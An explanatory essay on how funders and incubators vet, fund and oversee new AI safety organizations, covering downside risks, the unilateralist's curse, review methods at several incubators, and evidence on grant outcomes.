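# Vetting, staged funding and advisory oversight of new AI safety organizations

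## What harm could a new AI safety organization do, and what is meant to prevent it?

An AI safety organization is a charity, company or research group that works to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence, especially the risk that very capable systems cause a catastrophe. Some do technical research, such as testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Others work on government policy, run public campaigns or train newcomers to the field. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd (2025) estimated that roughly 150 of these organizations had come out of the AI safety community. Kidd helps run MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, and declares an interest as a founder himself.

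Founders with a plausible way of earning revenue can look for investors, but others depend on philanthropic funders: foundations, pooled donor funds and rich individuals who don't expect their money back. An incubator sometimes acts as an intermediary between funder and founder. It is a program that helps people start organizations by supplying some mix of ideas, co-founders, advice and initial money. Ben Snodin describes a year of such work at Rethink Priorities, a research charity. His team gathered project ideas, ranked them, developed the best into concrete proposals and looked for founders. The work produced one project that the charity ran itself and one outside project that he hoped would launch the following January.

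More often, the founders start the process. Two or three people write a page on what they would do and why it would help, show it to others, and apply to an incubator or a funder's open call. If a funder agrees, the founders receive a seed grant, the first money given to a new organization, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. A team with no legal entity can take the money through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that legally houses the project and holds its funds. Any larger grants come later.

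### The kinds of harm

Most organizations that fail waste some money and a few years of their founders' time. Downside risk is the separate chance that a project leaves the world worse off than if nobody had started it. The people running the project can find this harm hard to notice. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a first-year medical student who takes charge at a road accident. The first aid looks helpful, but a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance doesn't call because the student has stepped in.

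The harm most specific to this field is capabilities spillover, where safety work also helps others build more powerful AI. Kidd names two start-ups, Mechanize and Calaveras, that came out of AI safety circles and went on to make training material for AI developers.

A new organization can also damage the reputation of others working on the same cause. The 80,000 Hours guide gives the example of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose head, Sam Bankman-Fried, had presented his career as an application of effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. When prosecutors charged him with fraud in December 2022, the causes he had supported suffered too. FTX was far bigger than any seed-funded charity, so a new charity would probably do less damage. For example, a founder might pitch a half-formed idea to many sympathetic millionaires, come across as naive,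 and leave them less willing to meet the next person with a similar plan.

A policy group that forces an issue into party politics too early may also do harm by hardening opposition that a slower effort would have avoided. 80,000 Hours thinks AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest field it recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and much of the work is getting groups with conflicting interests to cooperate.

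A new organization can also draw talented people away from better work. The loss is greatest when the founder is unusually persuasive and the recruits would otherwise have done something useful. An announcement alone can also keep people from useful work. 80,000 Hours says that its early promise to research high-impact careers delayed others in its community from starting similar projects. If it had never followed through, the work would have remained undone while others assumed it was being done.

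Mistreatment of staff gets less attention. The closest entry in the 80,000 Hours guide is interpersonal conflict, which the guide treats mainly as a threat to trust and recruitment across a field, but the harm to the people involved also matters. In a five-person organization with nobody above the founder, for example, he could bully junior researchers who depend on him for visas and references. His research idea might be excellent, and even the closest scrutiny of it would not reveal the bullying.

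### The unilateralist's curse

A founder can do most of these things while sincerely trying to help. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why a community of well-meaning people will do them more often than the judgement of its typical member would suggest. They consider a harmful project that any of several people could start without permission. All of them care only about the common good, and their estimates of the project's value scatter around the truth. Those who see the harm do nothing, but the project goes ahead if even one person is optimistic enough to think it good. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever has most overvalued the item. One of their historical examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which plenty of people could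 have carried out in the 1850s. Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, did so in 1859 with a dozen or two from England, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

The arithmetic is short. Let p be the probability that any one would-be founder wrongly approves a harmful project, and let n be the number of would-be founders. Each refrains with probability 1 − p. If they judge independently, all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that somebody starts the project is

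1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten people (n = 10) each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead with a harmful project (p = 0.1), the chance that at least one of them does is about 65%.

| Would-be founders | Each errs 10% of the time | Each errs 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 41% | 14% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 20 | 88% | 46% |

The two error rates come from *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a post about groups that campaign on the moral status of AI systems. The post supposes that there are ten such groups, and that looking hard for flaws in their own plans lowers each group's error rate by three percentage points and criticism from outsiders lowers it by another four. The numbers are made up, but they show how much a modest improvement in individual judgement helps when many people can act.

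In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, each person's estimate of a project's value equals the true value plus a random error, and p is the chance that the error makes a negative value look positive. This mistake is rare when a project would be an obvious disaster and much more common when it would be only somewhat harmful. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, p is about 16%, and with four people there is a roughly even chance that at least one goes ahead.

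The main weakness in applying this reasoning to founding organizations is its assumption that founders judge independently. Would-be founders in a small field read the same forums and ask the same few people for advice, so their mistakes overlap. If their mistakes overlapped completely, the chance in the example would fall back to 10%, however many founders there were. The overlap also makes consultation less useful, since the colleague a founder asks probably has the same blind spot.

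The formula also assumes that people act on their own impression and ignore what the inaction of others implies. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post based on jury-voting theory, drops this assumption. A rational altruist notices that her decision matters only if nobody else acts, and that if nobody else acts, the others probably saw something wrong. But if everyone reasons this way and holds back, their inaction is no longer informative, and she has only her own impression to rely on. The solution is for people with a favorable impression to act only some of the time. Suppose fifteen people each have a 75% chance of judging a project correctly, harmful and beneficial projects are equally likely, and both kinds of error are equally bad. If they act naively, somebody launches a harmful project almost 99% of the time. Working through the post's model shows that rational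 altruists would launch a harmful project about 43% of the time and fail to launch a good one about 18% of the time. A simple majority vote would make either error less than 2% of the time.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants. In some, members of the public played economic games; in others, elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers and judges, and AI researchers responded to scenarios. People usually acted too readily, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and this made them less prone to act too readily when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Some AI safety founders may be in that position, though responding to a scenario is very different from quitting a job to start a charity.

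A broader objection is that society already does plenty to hold back new initiatives. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, lists conformity, loyalty, the punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things, and argues that a general rule of deference would only slow progress further. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks have often been responsible for progress, and that the curse may even have done net good by offsetting an excess of deference. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) argues that a chemist with a promising but possibly toxic molecule should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the danger. The curse matters when there is no such later stage, because the harm is extreme but unlikely, regulation is weak or the technology is new. Armstrong thought future AI combined all three.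 He also thought small companies had less reason to worry than large ones, since regulators can more easily restrict small companies' products afterwards.

The unilateralist's curse is milder when an act is reversible, and someone can usually close an organization, whereas nobody could recall the rabbits. But the people most likely to misjudge an idea are also likely to execute it badly, which the basic model leaves out because it treats a project as equally valuable whoever runs it. Founders who go ahead because they misjudged an idea may therefore do more damage than an average founder would.

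The same arithmetic applies to vetoes, which let a single mistaken reviewer block a good project. If ten reviewers must all approve a good project, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 65% chance that the project will be rejected. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the unilateralist's curse.

### How large is the harm?

None of this shows how bad the harmful projects are, and informed people disagree about that. Kidd argued that people who worry about AI tend to be skeptical and risk-averse, that founding organizations takes a different mindset, and that the field should do more to attract people who have it. In a comment on Kidd's post, Cleo Nardo replied that AI safety founders *should* be risk-averse, because in AI safety "the downside is just as unlimited as the upside." Start-up investors can lose only their stake, while their gains have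 no ceiling, so a large portfolio of long shots can be profitable.

One harmful venture can wipe out the gains from a whole portfolio. If an investor puts 1 into each of ten start-ups, and nine fail while the tenth makes a profit of 30, the investor is up 21. If one of the nine failures did damage of 30 instead of just losing its 1, the portfolio would be down 8. Effective altruists often say that a few projects produce most of the good. *Counterproductive Altruism*, by Kokotajlo and Oprea, argues that the reasons for believing this are equally reasons to expect a few projects to produce most of the harm. On that view, stopping one terrible venture might be worth more than starting several decent ones.

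Kidd answered that it is relatively hard for a new organization to have a significant negative impact, because the whole economy is already pushing AI capabilities forward and a small start-up adds little. His exceptions were a new frontier AI company on the scale of the French developer Mistral, a toxic advocacy organization, and perhaps Mechanize and Calaveras. Elsewhere in the thread, he contrasted those two start-ups with his 150 or so safety organizations, though he expected there were others he didn't know of.

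That ratio offers only limited reassurance. Another commenter asked whether the central examples of AI safety founders were actually the people behind OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind. Kidd had in mind groups like METR and Redwood Research, which study and test AI systems. If the large developers are included, counting organizations is not very informative, because any one developer probably has more effect, good or bad, than all the small charities combined. People also disagree about whether more ordinary organizations do good or harm. Kidd listed seven organizations that the incubator Halcyon Futures had helped to launch, and one commenter felt excited about two, quite negative about one, and neutral or confused about the rest.

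Kidd's reply is strongest on capabilities spillover from small research groups, where the comparison with the rest of the economy is apt. It is much weaker on reputation and policy, because the field is small and one loud organization can be a large part of it. Kidd acknowledges this by making an exception for toxic advocacy. So how much caution makes sense probably depends far more on the type of project than on a general view about founders.

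A similar argument took place in 2021 over the write-up of the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, a one-year trial of ways to help people start organizations for the benefit of the long-term future. The commenter An1lam called the concern about downside risk "real but overblown", fearing that funders would refuse anything that might do harm when they should ask whether a project, or their whole portfolio, was good in expectation. Jade Leung, who had started the trial partly because she shared the worry about excessive caution, replied that with these stakes she still worried more about too little care than too much. She wanted founders to show that they had thought about the risks, and she would back a project with some remaining danger if its expected value was high and the founder had sensible plans for reducing the danger. An1lam concluded that they mostly agreed but started from different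 assumptions about the size of the risk.

Nardo's point makes An1lam's standard harder to apply than it sounds, because the expected value of a portfolio with a long tail of losses depends mostly on the tail, which nobody can estimate well. Another participant in the 2021 thread, who had earlier warned about accidental harm, concluded that being able to close a bad project matters more than preventing every bad project from starting, except for projects that would be very harmful from the very beginning.

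### Five safeguards

Funders and incubators have five main tools against these harms. In expert review, people who know the field judge the founding idea before anyone commits money. In staged funding, a funder gives a small sum first and decides on a larger one after seeing results. Oversight can come from an advisory board, which has no legal power, or from a governing board, whose directors or trustees are legally responsible for the organization and can usually dismiss its head. A fiscal sponsor may also exercise some control. A publication condition is a promise, in a grant agreement or an internal policy, to restrict or review what the organization publishes, mainly to limit capabilities spillover. A shutdown criterion is a result or date, fixed in advance, that leads to closing the project.

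A safeguard "worked" could mean that it prevented harm, that it saved money, or that it did either without losing good projects. A false acceptance is a grant to a project that the funder should have refused, and a false rejection is the refusal of a project that deserved the money. False rejections have to count against a safeguard, because otherwise a funder could prevent every harm that depends on the grant, and save the entire budget, by refusing everyone. They are also harder to find than false acceptances, because a refused founder often takes another job, while a bad organization that received a grant leaves accounts, staff and publications.

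## How do incubators and funders review a founding idea?

Expert review is the earliest of the five safeguards. What reviewers assess depends on where the incubator starts. Some incubators choose an idea and then look for people to carry it out, while others choose promising people and help them find an idea. In *The Rethink Priorities Existential Security Team's strategy*, Snodin (2023) calls these approaches "project first" and "founder first". He thought an unusually good match between founder and project might matter as much as the choice of project, because a project that sounds better in the abstract can still achieve nothing, or do harm, if the founder runs it badly.

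The order also affects how likely a refusal is to stop an idea. When an idea-first incubator drops an idea, usually no founder is waiting to take it elsewhere. A founder who brings her own idea can try other funders after a refusal and needs only one to say yes, so the unilateralist's curse applies to funders too.

### Starting with the idea

In 2023 Snodin's team at Rethink Priorities started with about 300 ideas for reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The team seriously considered 19 of them, looked for founders for four, and by December was about to launch one, which would prepare university students for careers in US AI policy. Snodin estimated that the work took about 2.5 staff-years.

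Ideas were dropped for many reasons besides being weak or dangerous. Partway through, the team decided to work only on AI, which ruled out its ideas about pandemics. It also found fewer suitable founders than it had hoped for, and funders were more skeptical of incubation than it had expected.

Rethink Priorities' *Concrete projects for reducing existential risk* describes the team's early steps and lists twenty of the surviving ideas. About four-fifths of the original ideas came from outside the team. Three researchers scored them, spending roughly two minutes on each. One or two experts in the relevant fields then flagged any of the top ideas that seemed especially promising or unpromising. Next, one researcher spent about half an hour on each of the top 30, and a colleague checked the reasoning. The team went back to the experts about some ideas. All this took about 100 hours.

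The researchers didn't put much weight on the result. They guessed there was about a 40% chance that they would drop any given idea after another five to ten hours of work, roughly the rate in their previous round. At that rate, they would drop about eight ideas from a list of twenty.

The two-minute scores went into a weighted factor model. Reviewers score every idea on the same criteria, weight each score by how much the criterion matters, and add up the results. Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that mostly starts global health and animal welfare charities, also uses these models. It likes them partly because researchers have to ask the same questions about every idea and can trace a surprising total back to the factor that produced it.

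The criteria in Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* were potential impact, cost, downside risk, pilotability (how easily someone could try the idea on a small scale) and neglectedness (how few others are working on it). The table applies them to two ideas, using invented weights and scores. Scores run from 0 to 10 and higher is always better, so a 10 for downside risk means almost no danger.

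| Criterion | Weight | National advertising campaign on AI risk | Database of AI accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential impact | 0.40 | 10 | 5 |
| Cost | 0.15 | 6 | 8 |
| Downside risk | 0.20 | 2 | 9 |
| Pilotability | 0.10 | 8 | 7 |
| Neglectedness | 0.15 | 8 | 4 |
| Weighted total | 1.00 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

The campaign gets the highest total, although the reviewers think it could easily backfire. Cutting its downside score from 2 to 0 would only lower its total to 6.9. Because the model adds the scores, a large possible benefit can offset a large possible harm. That may be reasonable when the two are of similar size, but the scale stops at 0, so a project that could do a hundred times more harm than anything else on the list gets the same score as the worst project in an ordinary batch. One remedy would be to set a minimum score, so that any idea below, for example, 4 on downside risk goes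 to a separate discussion, whatever its total.

The Rethink Priorities team made some of these judgements outside the model. It left some of the ideas it considered most promising off the public list because they were confidential, sensitive or particularly high-risk. For several of the ideas it did publish, it said it would encourage only a small number of well-placed people to try them.

Averages can also hide a warning. Scores of 8, 8 and 2 have the same average as three 6s, but the reviewer who gave the 2 may have noticed a danger that the other two missed. According to Snodin, in an earlier version of the exercise, in 2022, the team grouped ideas by both their average rank and how much the scorers disagreed. That seems worth copying, since it needs no extra scoring and shows the team which ideas to debate.

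By the end of 2023, Snodin thought the systematic scoring probably hadn't been the best choice. He would have preferred to focus on "getting and really understanding the views of central AI x-risk [existential risk] people". Another option was to build deep knowledge of one area, such as US AI policy, before looking at specific ideas. He stressed that he held these views with low confidence.

His own account of the team supports him, though. Its members had between one and five years' experience of work on existential risk, and knew less about AI than about some of the other risks. At least once, they were surprised by how crowded an area was after a check they had thought was fairly thorough. Their scores could only reflect what they knew, and they couldn't have learned much about AI policy in two minutes. But a review based on the opinions of a few leading people would miss whatever those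 people all overlook. A team could interview them first and fill in the scores afterwards.

The Charity Entrepreneurship program, now run by the nonprofit Ambitious Impact, also starts with ideas but researches them far more. According to its *Idea Sort Report*, its researchers cut more than 1,000 ideas to about 100 in 2020 using cost-effectiveness estimates, expert opinion, weighted factor models and a looser method they called informed consideration. For the 2022 program, they planned to spend about 150 hours on short reports, which included expert interviews and a search for evidence against each idea. They would then spend another 700 to 900 hours on the five to ten remaining ideas before recommending two to four. Each finalist would therefore get between 70 and 180 hours, whereas Rethink Priorities spent at most about an hour on each idea before publishing its list, and studied only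 a few further.

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Expert View* explains that the program consults experts at three stages but doesn't rely on them alone, because human judgement is prone to bias. Founders usually join after the research. On the application form for its 2026 cohorts, the program said that it reserved only a minority of places for people with their own ideas and had already filled them.

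An AI safety incubator could spend as many hours researching an idea as Charity Entrepreneurship does, but it would have less evidence to work with. Someone who wants to start a vaccination charity can look up trials, prices and disease rates, whereas there are no trials of groups that try to get AI companies to coordinate. A hundred hours of research would probably reveal that three other groups are already doing the same thing, or that a key official hates the idea. It would reveal much less about whether a campaign will turn AI safety into a party-political fight. The program's selection also lacks an outside check. Giving What We Can's *Charity Entrepreneurship* credits the program with launching over 50 charities by 2025, but says Giving What We Can knows of no direct evaluation of the program by the charity evaluators it relies on.

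### Starting with the founders

Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit that incubates AI safety organizations, mixes the two orders. *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship*, a guide for founders, lists it as accepting people who don't have an idea yet, but Catalyze Impact originally planned to ask researchers to propose a direction as well. In the 2023 plan, written to raise money for a pilot, it said its staff would make a first selection of the proposals and show those to "a panel of experts with diverse opinions". It would judge each proposal by whether it had a clear path to impact, whether it could grow and how promising the panel found it.

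Possible harm wasn't one of these criteria. Catalyze did list speeding up AI capabilities among the risks of the whole program, but thought it unlikely and relied mainly on choosing founders who cared about safety and helping them protect their mission. Ryan Kidd, a donor and unpaid adviser to Catalyze, commented on its proposal and recommended that it weigh each project's effect on capabilities against its value for safety. He also suggested finding another adviser with experience judging "dual-use" research, which could also advance capabilities.

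The pilot ran in London over the winter of 2024–25. Catalyze Impact (2025) reported over 200 applicants and 11 organizations. The applicants were individuals, many of whom would have needed a co-founder, so these figures don't show what share of ideas the reviewers accepted. Catalyze's later progress updates don't mention the panel. In September 2025, Catalyze advertised for new staff who would have a part in final admission decisions.

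A dual-use reviewer would have been useful for the ideas of at least two of the pilot's founders. Jacques Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta each planned to automate AI safety research, and a system that can do safety research can probably do other AI research too. In the descriptions Catalyze Impact published, Thibodeau said he would keep some of his tools private, partly for this reason. Mehta's description didn't discuss the problem.

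BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, moves much faster. As of November 2026, its *Incubator Week* brings pairs of potential co-founders to San Francisco for five days, and they don't need a polished idea. They work out how AI might cause a catastrophe, design something that could help, call experts and then pitch to BlueDot, which can provide a grant within two weeks. In the autumn 2025 version in London, founders were to identify the top experts on Monday, phone them by Tuesday evening and pitch on Friday.

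The experts advise the founders, but BlueDot makes the decision. A founder might leave an expert's serious objection out of the pitch, perhaps because she believes she has dealt with it. The threat analysis doesn't make up for that omission, because it covers only the harm AI might do, and a reviewer must also consider the harm the new organization might do.

Constellation, a research center in Berkeley that houses more than 25 AI safety organizations, takes founders at a later stage. Its Founders Residency gives three to six teams six months of desk space, advice and introductions, and the next cohort starts in January 2027. Applicants must already have decided what to build. One of Constellation's four published selection criteria is "a tested thesis", meaning a plan the founders have tried out on people who know the area. Constellation also asks for references, and the program lead talks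 to strong applicants once or twice.

This makes good use of other people's expertise, but the founder chooses the people. A founder who consulted eight experts and convinced two can list those two as references. Unless the program lead asks about the other six, the application will look the same as one from a founder who convinced everyone.

Funders also use both orders. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) starts with gaps in the field, such as policy work in neglected countries, and looks for founders to fill them. In September 2026, it was also inviting founders to bring their own ideas through a call named Project Tailwind. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, founders submit a written proposal, have a short pitch meeting with staff and receive a quick decision. The foundation screens out proposals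 unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, and strongly recommends that founders first talk to anyone who may already be working on the problem.

Catalyze, BlueDot, Constellation and Coefficient Giving don't include possible harm in the selection criteria described here. Their staff may well ask about it anyway, and a published question would attract rehearsed answers. But reviewers can easily skip an unwritten criterion in a short meeting, especially when they are busy. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving recruitment post, describes donors hoping to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, with only a tiny number of people able to vet the opportunities.

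### A funding panel's decisions

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project of 2020–21 published more than most about what its reviewers decided. In autumn 2020, ten people joined its part-time fellowship without being tied to any idea. Nine finished, in seven groups, and five groups applied for funding of up to $100,000. A panel of Claire Zabel, Jonas Vollmer, Kit Harris and Sjir Hoeijmakers rejected two groups and offered money to three, according to the project's post-mortem.

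Josh Jacobson accepted $53,000 for six months of research into physical protections for life and productivity, such as cleaner air and preparations for nuclear war. A team that wanted to explore ways to grow the effective altruism community got an offer of $30,000 for three months. The panel invited another fellow to apply for $16,000 for a career change. The organizers expected both smaller offers to go unused.

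A reader asked in the comments whether larger sums would have changed the recipients' minds. One of the organizers replied that the panel hadn't been short of money and that the $30,000 was more than the team had requested. Both plans were open-ended, and the panel was unsure what the people would do. In the $16,000 case, the panel kept the offer low to discourage the fellow's original idea while still supporting the fellow. A review can therefore back a person while turning down the project. This is a gentler way to stop a bad idea, and perhaps a more effective one, because it gives the founder something else to do.

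The organizers, who had coached the fellows every week for ten weeks, also admitted to "blindspots in our enthusiasm for fellows" and said they hadn't fully challenged the fellows on the limits of their expertise. The panel, which hadn't coached them, trusted the fellows less and preferred short grants with frequent check-ins. This is a good argument for separating coaching from judging, though BlueDot does both.

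In spring 2021 the project tried the opposite order, starting with 15 promising ideas that the organizers picked from existing lists. For each idea they approached an "idea patron", a respected member of the community who could advise whoever took it on. Only one idea got as far as the patron assessing possible founders. Some patrons lost enthusiasm as they discussed their ideas in detail, and other ideas needed more development or more support than the project could promise. As at Rethink Priorities, a few hours of closer attention often changed people's minds, so a reviewer who has only half an hour will probably approve some ideas that they would reject after a full day's review.

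The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project's organizers thought the possible harm from longtermist ventures could equal or exceed the possible benefit. They reported that some funders were reluctant to support untested ideas that risked harm without supervision. Those funders might be more willing if the founders were unusually aware of the dangers, had trusted and actively involved advisers, and first tried risky steps on a small, temporary scale.

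They also warned incubators against leaving the judgement of ideas to outside experts. They argued that almost no idea is good "in a vacuum", because its value depends on who carries it out, and that only the incubator's staff see both the idea and the applicants. This fits fairly well with Snodin's wish to learn more from leading experts, despite the apparent conflict. Experts can identify a dangerous flaw in an idea, and staff who understand the flaw can judge whether a particular founder would avoid it. Snodin and the project's organizers both concluded that an incubator's team needs real experience in the area where it wants to start organizations, and both doubted whether their own teams had the right background.

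### Questions for a review that looks for harm

Reviewers have attached specific warnings to many of the ideas above. Together, these suggest what someone with the job of looking for harm should ask:

- Could a poor attempt spoil the field for a better one? Rethink Priorities had this worry about large public prizes for AI safety research and about searches for new researchers, particularly when a project is one of the first in its area.
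- Would another group make cooperation harder? Several organizations were already working on voluntary safety standards for AI companies. Rethink Priorities thought that newcomers could easily get in the way, and urged them to coordinate with the others before acting.
- Could the work advance AI capabilities, and would these founders notice? Rethink Priorities suggested lending engineers to safety researchers, but warned that the founders would need a thorough understanding of safety research to choose the right partners. Kidd's advice to Catalyze Impact about a dual-use reviewer addresses the same problem.
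- What might the wrong people learn from the project? A group that tracks who could build biological weapons might spread the message that such weapons are getting cheaper, one of the dangers Rethink Priorities identified.
- Who has already considered this idea and decided against it? The question follows from the unilateralist's curse as Bostrom and colleagues describe it. A reviewer could ask for the names of people who advised against the project and phone one of them.
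- Could an existing organization do it more safely? Coefficient Giving tells founders that a new team inside an established organization is sometimes better. Snodin found that many AI ideas needed an existing team to take them up more than they needed a new organization.
- Is the idea still good with these founders? The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project's organizers worried about incubators pushing people into ambitious projects that they couldn't carry out well. A plan to brief senators might be excellent for a former Senate aide and harmful for a recent graduate who has never met one.
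- Which risky steps could the founders try on a small scale and then undo? The funders described by the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project were more open to a project when its founders had an answer. A private trial with five officials is easier to take back than a national launch, and it gives the funder something to look at before deciding on a larger grant.

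## How well do expert reviewers tell good ventures from bad ones?

Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, 5 of which would do harm. Its reviewers catch 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly refuse 20% of the rest. They therefore refuse 4 harmful projects and 19 harmless ones, and 1 of the 77 funded projects is harmful. The harmful share falls from 5% to 1.3%, but the reviewers refuse almost five harmless projects for each harmful one.

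That tradeoff depends heavily on the base rate, the share of submitted proposals that are harmful. The table shows results for different base rates, with reviewer skill held constant.

| Harmful proposals per 100 | Harmful projects stopped | Harmless projects refused | Harmless refused per harmful stopped | Harmful share of funded projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 19.8 | 24.8 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 4.8 | 1.3% |
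| 10 | 8 | 18 | 2.3 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 1.0 | 5.9% |

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a harmful project does. Let b be the base rate, c the share of harmful projects that reviewers catch, and f the share of harmless ones they refuse. Let H be the average damage from a harmful project and V the average benefit of a harmless one. Leaving aside the reviewers' time, the review does more good than funding everyone if

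c × b × H > f × (1 − b) × V

With a base rate of 5%, a harmful project has to do at least 4.75 times as much damage as a harmless one does good, and with a base rate of 1%, about 25 times as much. So Kidd, who thinks harmful organizations are rare, and Nardo, who thinks the possible losses are unlimited, could agree about how skilled reviewers are and still disagree about how strict they should be.

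As reviewers get stricter, they quickly start refusing many more harmless projects for each additional harmful one they stop. Suppose the same reviewers become warier, so that they catch 90% of the harmful projects but refuse 40% of the rest. If 5 in 100 proposals are harmful, they now stop 4.5 harmful projects instead of 4, and refuse 38 harmless ones instead of 19. They therefore refuse 38 more harmless projects for each additional harmful one they stop.

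All these error rates are invented, and measured rates don't seem to exist for any AI safety funder. Most of the evidence is about whether reviewers can predict success, which is a related question.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's grants

The closest evidence comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled donor fund that made many small grants to individuals and new organizations, often for work on AI risk. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) checked what had become of grants from two rounds, November 2018 and April 2019, after the recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He searched for each recipient on Google and on two forums that the community uses, and mostly didn't contact anyone. He rated 23 grants worth about $804,000 and left out five, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

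| Sempere's rating | Grants | Share of grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 26% | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 22% | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | 13% | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 26% | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received about 40% of the money. Sempere gave a success rate of 30 to 40%, which he found intuitively disappointing but thought might be about right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few large successes. The 48% figure is very uncertain because he could find little about six of the grants, and it would rise to 74% if all six succeeded. When he followed up on some of the grants with no visible results, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

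The ratings are also relative to expectations, so a grant that nobody expected much from could count as a success while achieving very little. Sempere published two of the ratings in detail. One was for Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His average audience rose from about 20,000 views per video to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But Sempere said the real test was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he couldn't measure. The other rating, for a community center in Moscow, relied mostly on the organizer's own account.

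The retrospective has two gaps that matter for the opening example. It has no category for harm, so a project that damaged the field would probably have been recorded as "not successful" or, if it drew a lot of attention, as a success. It also covers only funded projects, so it can't show how often reviewers rejected good ones.

Sempere observed that recipients who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to perform much better than the others. This is an impression from a couple of dozen cases, but it suggests that reviewers can find part of what they need to know in applicants' past work rather than in their proposals.

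The fund received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, which Asya Bergal (2023) wrote as its departing chair. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, raising the share it accepted from 16% to 30%. Its managers usually had other jobs and gave the fund between three and ten hours a week. For most applications, only one manager did the evaluation, and Bergal provided a second look. She saw no particular reason to think that the quality of the grants had declined.

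Bergal was less happy with the evaluations of some weaker reviewers. They sometimes wanted to reject a grant she thought would be really good, or missed a consideration that made a grant look pretty bad. She often couldn't tell from their summaries which had happened, so she had to read the whole application herself. In the comments on her post, Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, the fund's parent organization, added that quite a few grants that seemed marginal to some managers seemed "pretty negative" to others, particularly the more experienced ones. This is only testimony, but it addresses harm, unlike most of the better-measured studies. It suggests that experience helps reviewers notice harm, or at least makes them more inclined to suspect it.

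Later outside assessments looked at the fund's process more than its results. In 2023 Giving What We Can, which advises donors, spent about ten researcher-days on each of several funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund and a similar fund run by Longview Philanthropy. Its report, *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), recommended both. The report praised the Long-Term Future Fund's applicants and basic selection process, but criticized its slow responses and thin records of why it made grants. The researchers also said they knew of no clearly better option for donors in the area, a judgement that depends on the alternatives as much as on the fund.

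That endorsement has lapsed. In August 2026 EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with new full-time managers. According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page, the 2023 conclusion doesn't carry over to the new fund, and an evaluation is most likely in early 2027, once there are grants to review.

### Ambitious Impact's success rates

Charity incubation offers a longer record, because outcomes such as the number of children vaccinated can be counted. By early 2023 the Charity Entrepreneurship program had helped start 23 charities in four years. Charity Entrepreneurship's *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (2023) estimated that 40% of its charities matched or exceeded the cost-effectiveness of the strongest charities in their fields. Another 40% were in a steady state, meaning they had some impact but fell below that level or had less clear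 results. The remaining 20% had closed or might close. Every new charity was counted in the middle group for its first year.

Joey Savoie, a co-founder of the program, later said that about one third of its charities had come to lead their fields. He put the rate at about one tenth for charities started by others in the effective altruism movement, including through other incubators. The drop from 40% to a third may mean very little, because with 23 charities, two fewer successes would turn 39% into 30%.

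Readers of the 2023 announcement, which also advertised the next program, doubted the 40% figure. One thought about 5% was more likely for charities, given how often start-ups fail. Another called the rates "implausibly good" because the charities were young and small, running a charity well takes years to learn, and many charities achieve nothing or do harm. This reader suspected that some of the steady charities belonged in the group that might close.

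Savoie had two answers to the comparison with start-ups. Few charities compete to do the most good per dollar, so there are more easy wins than in business. A charity can also succeed at a smaller scale. One that spends $1 million a year and is twice as cost-effective as the best existing charities would count as a success, whereas a start-up investor would hardly notice a company of that size. He guessed that perhaps one in 25 of the program's charities had a significant chance of becoming as large as the start-ups investors hope for. These differences make the 40% figure easier to believe, but they also mean it can't show that charity reviewers pick winners better than start-up investors do.

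A more awkward objection was that the measurement might be circular. The program picks an idea because it estimates from its own research that the idea is highly cost-effective. If the founders carry it out competently, the same research implies that the charity is highly cost-effective. A mistake in the research would lead the program both to choose the wrong charity and to count it as a success.

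Savoie accepted that this was a real concern for almost any organization that works by helping others. His remedy was assessment by outsiders with no reason to favor the program, such as the charity evaluators GiveWell and Founders Pledge. The reader who had raised the problem agreed that a fresh look would expose most errors of logic. But outside evaluators probably use the same published studies as the program, so if those studies are misleading, the evaluators will be misled too.

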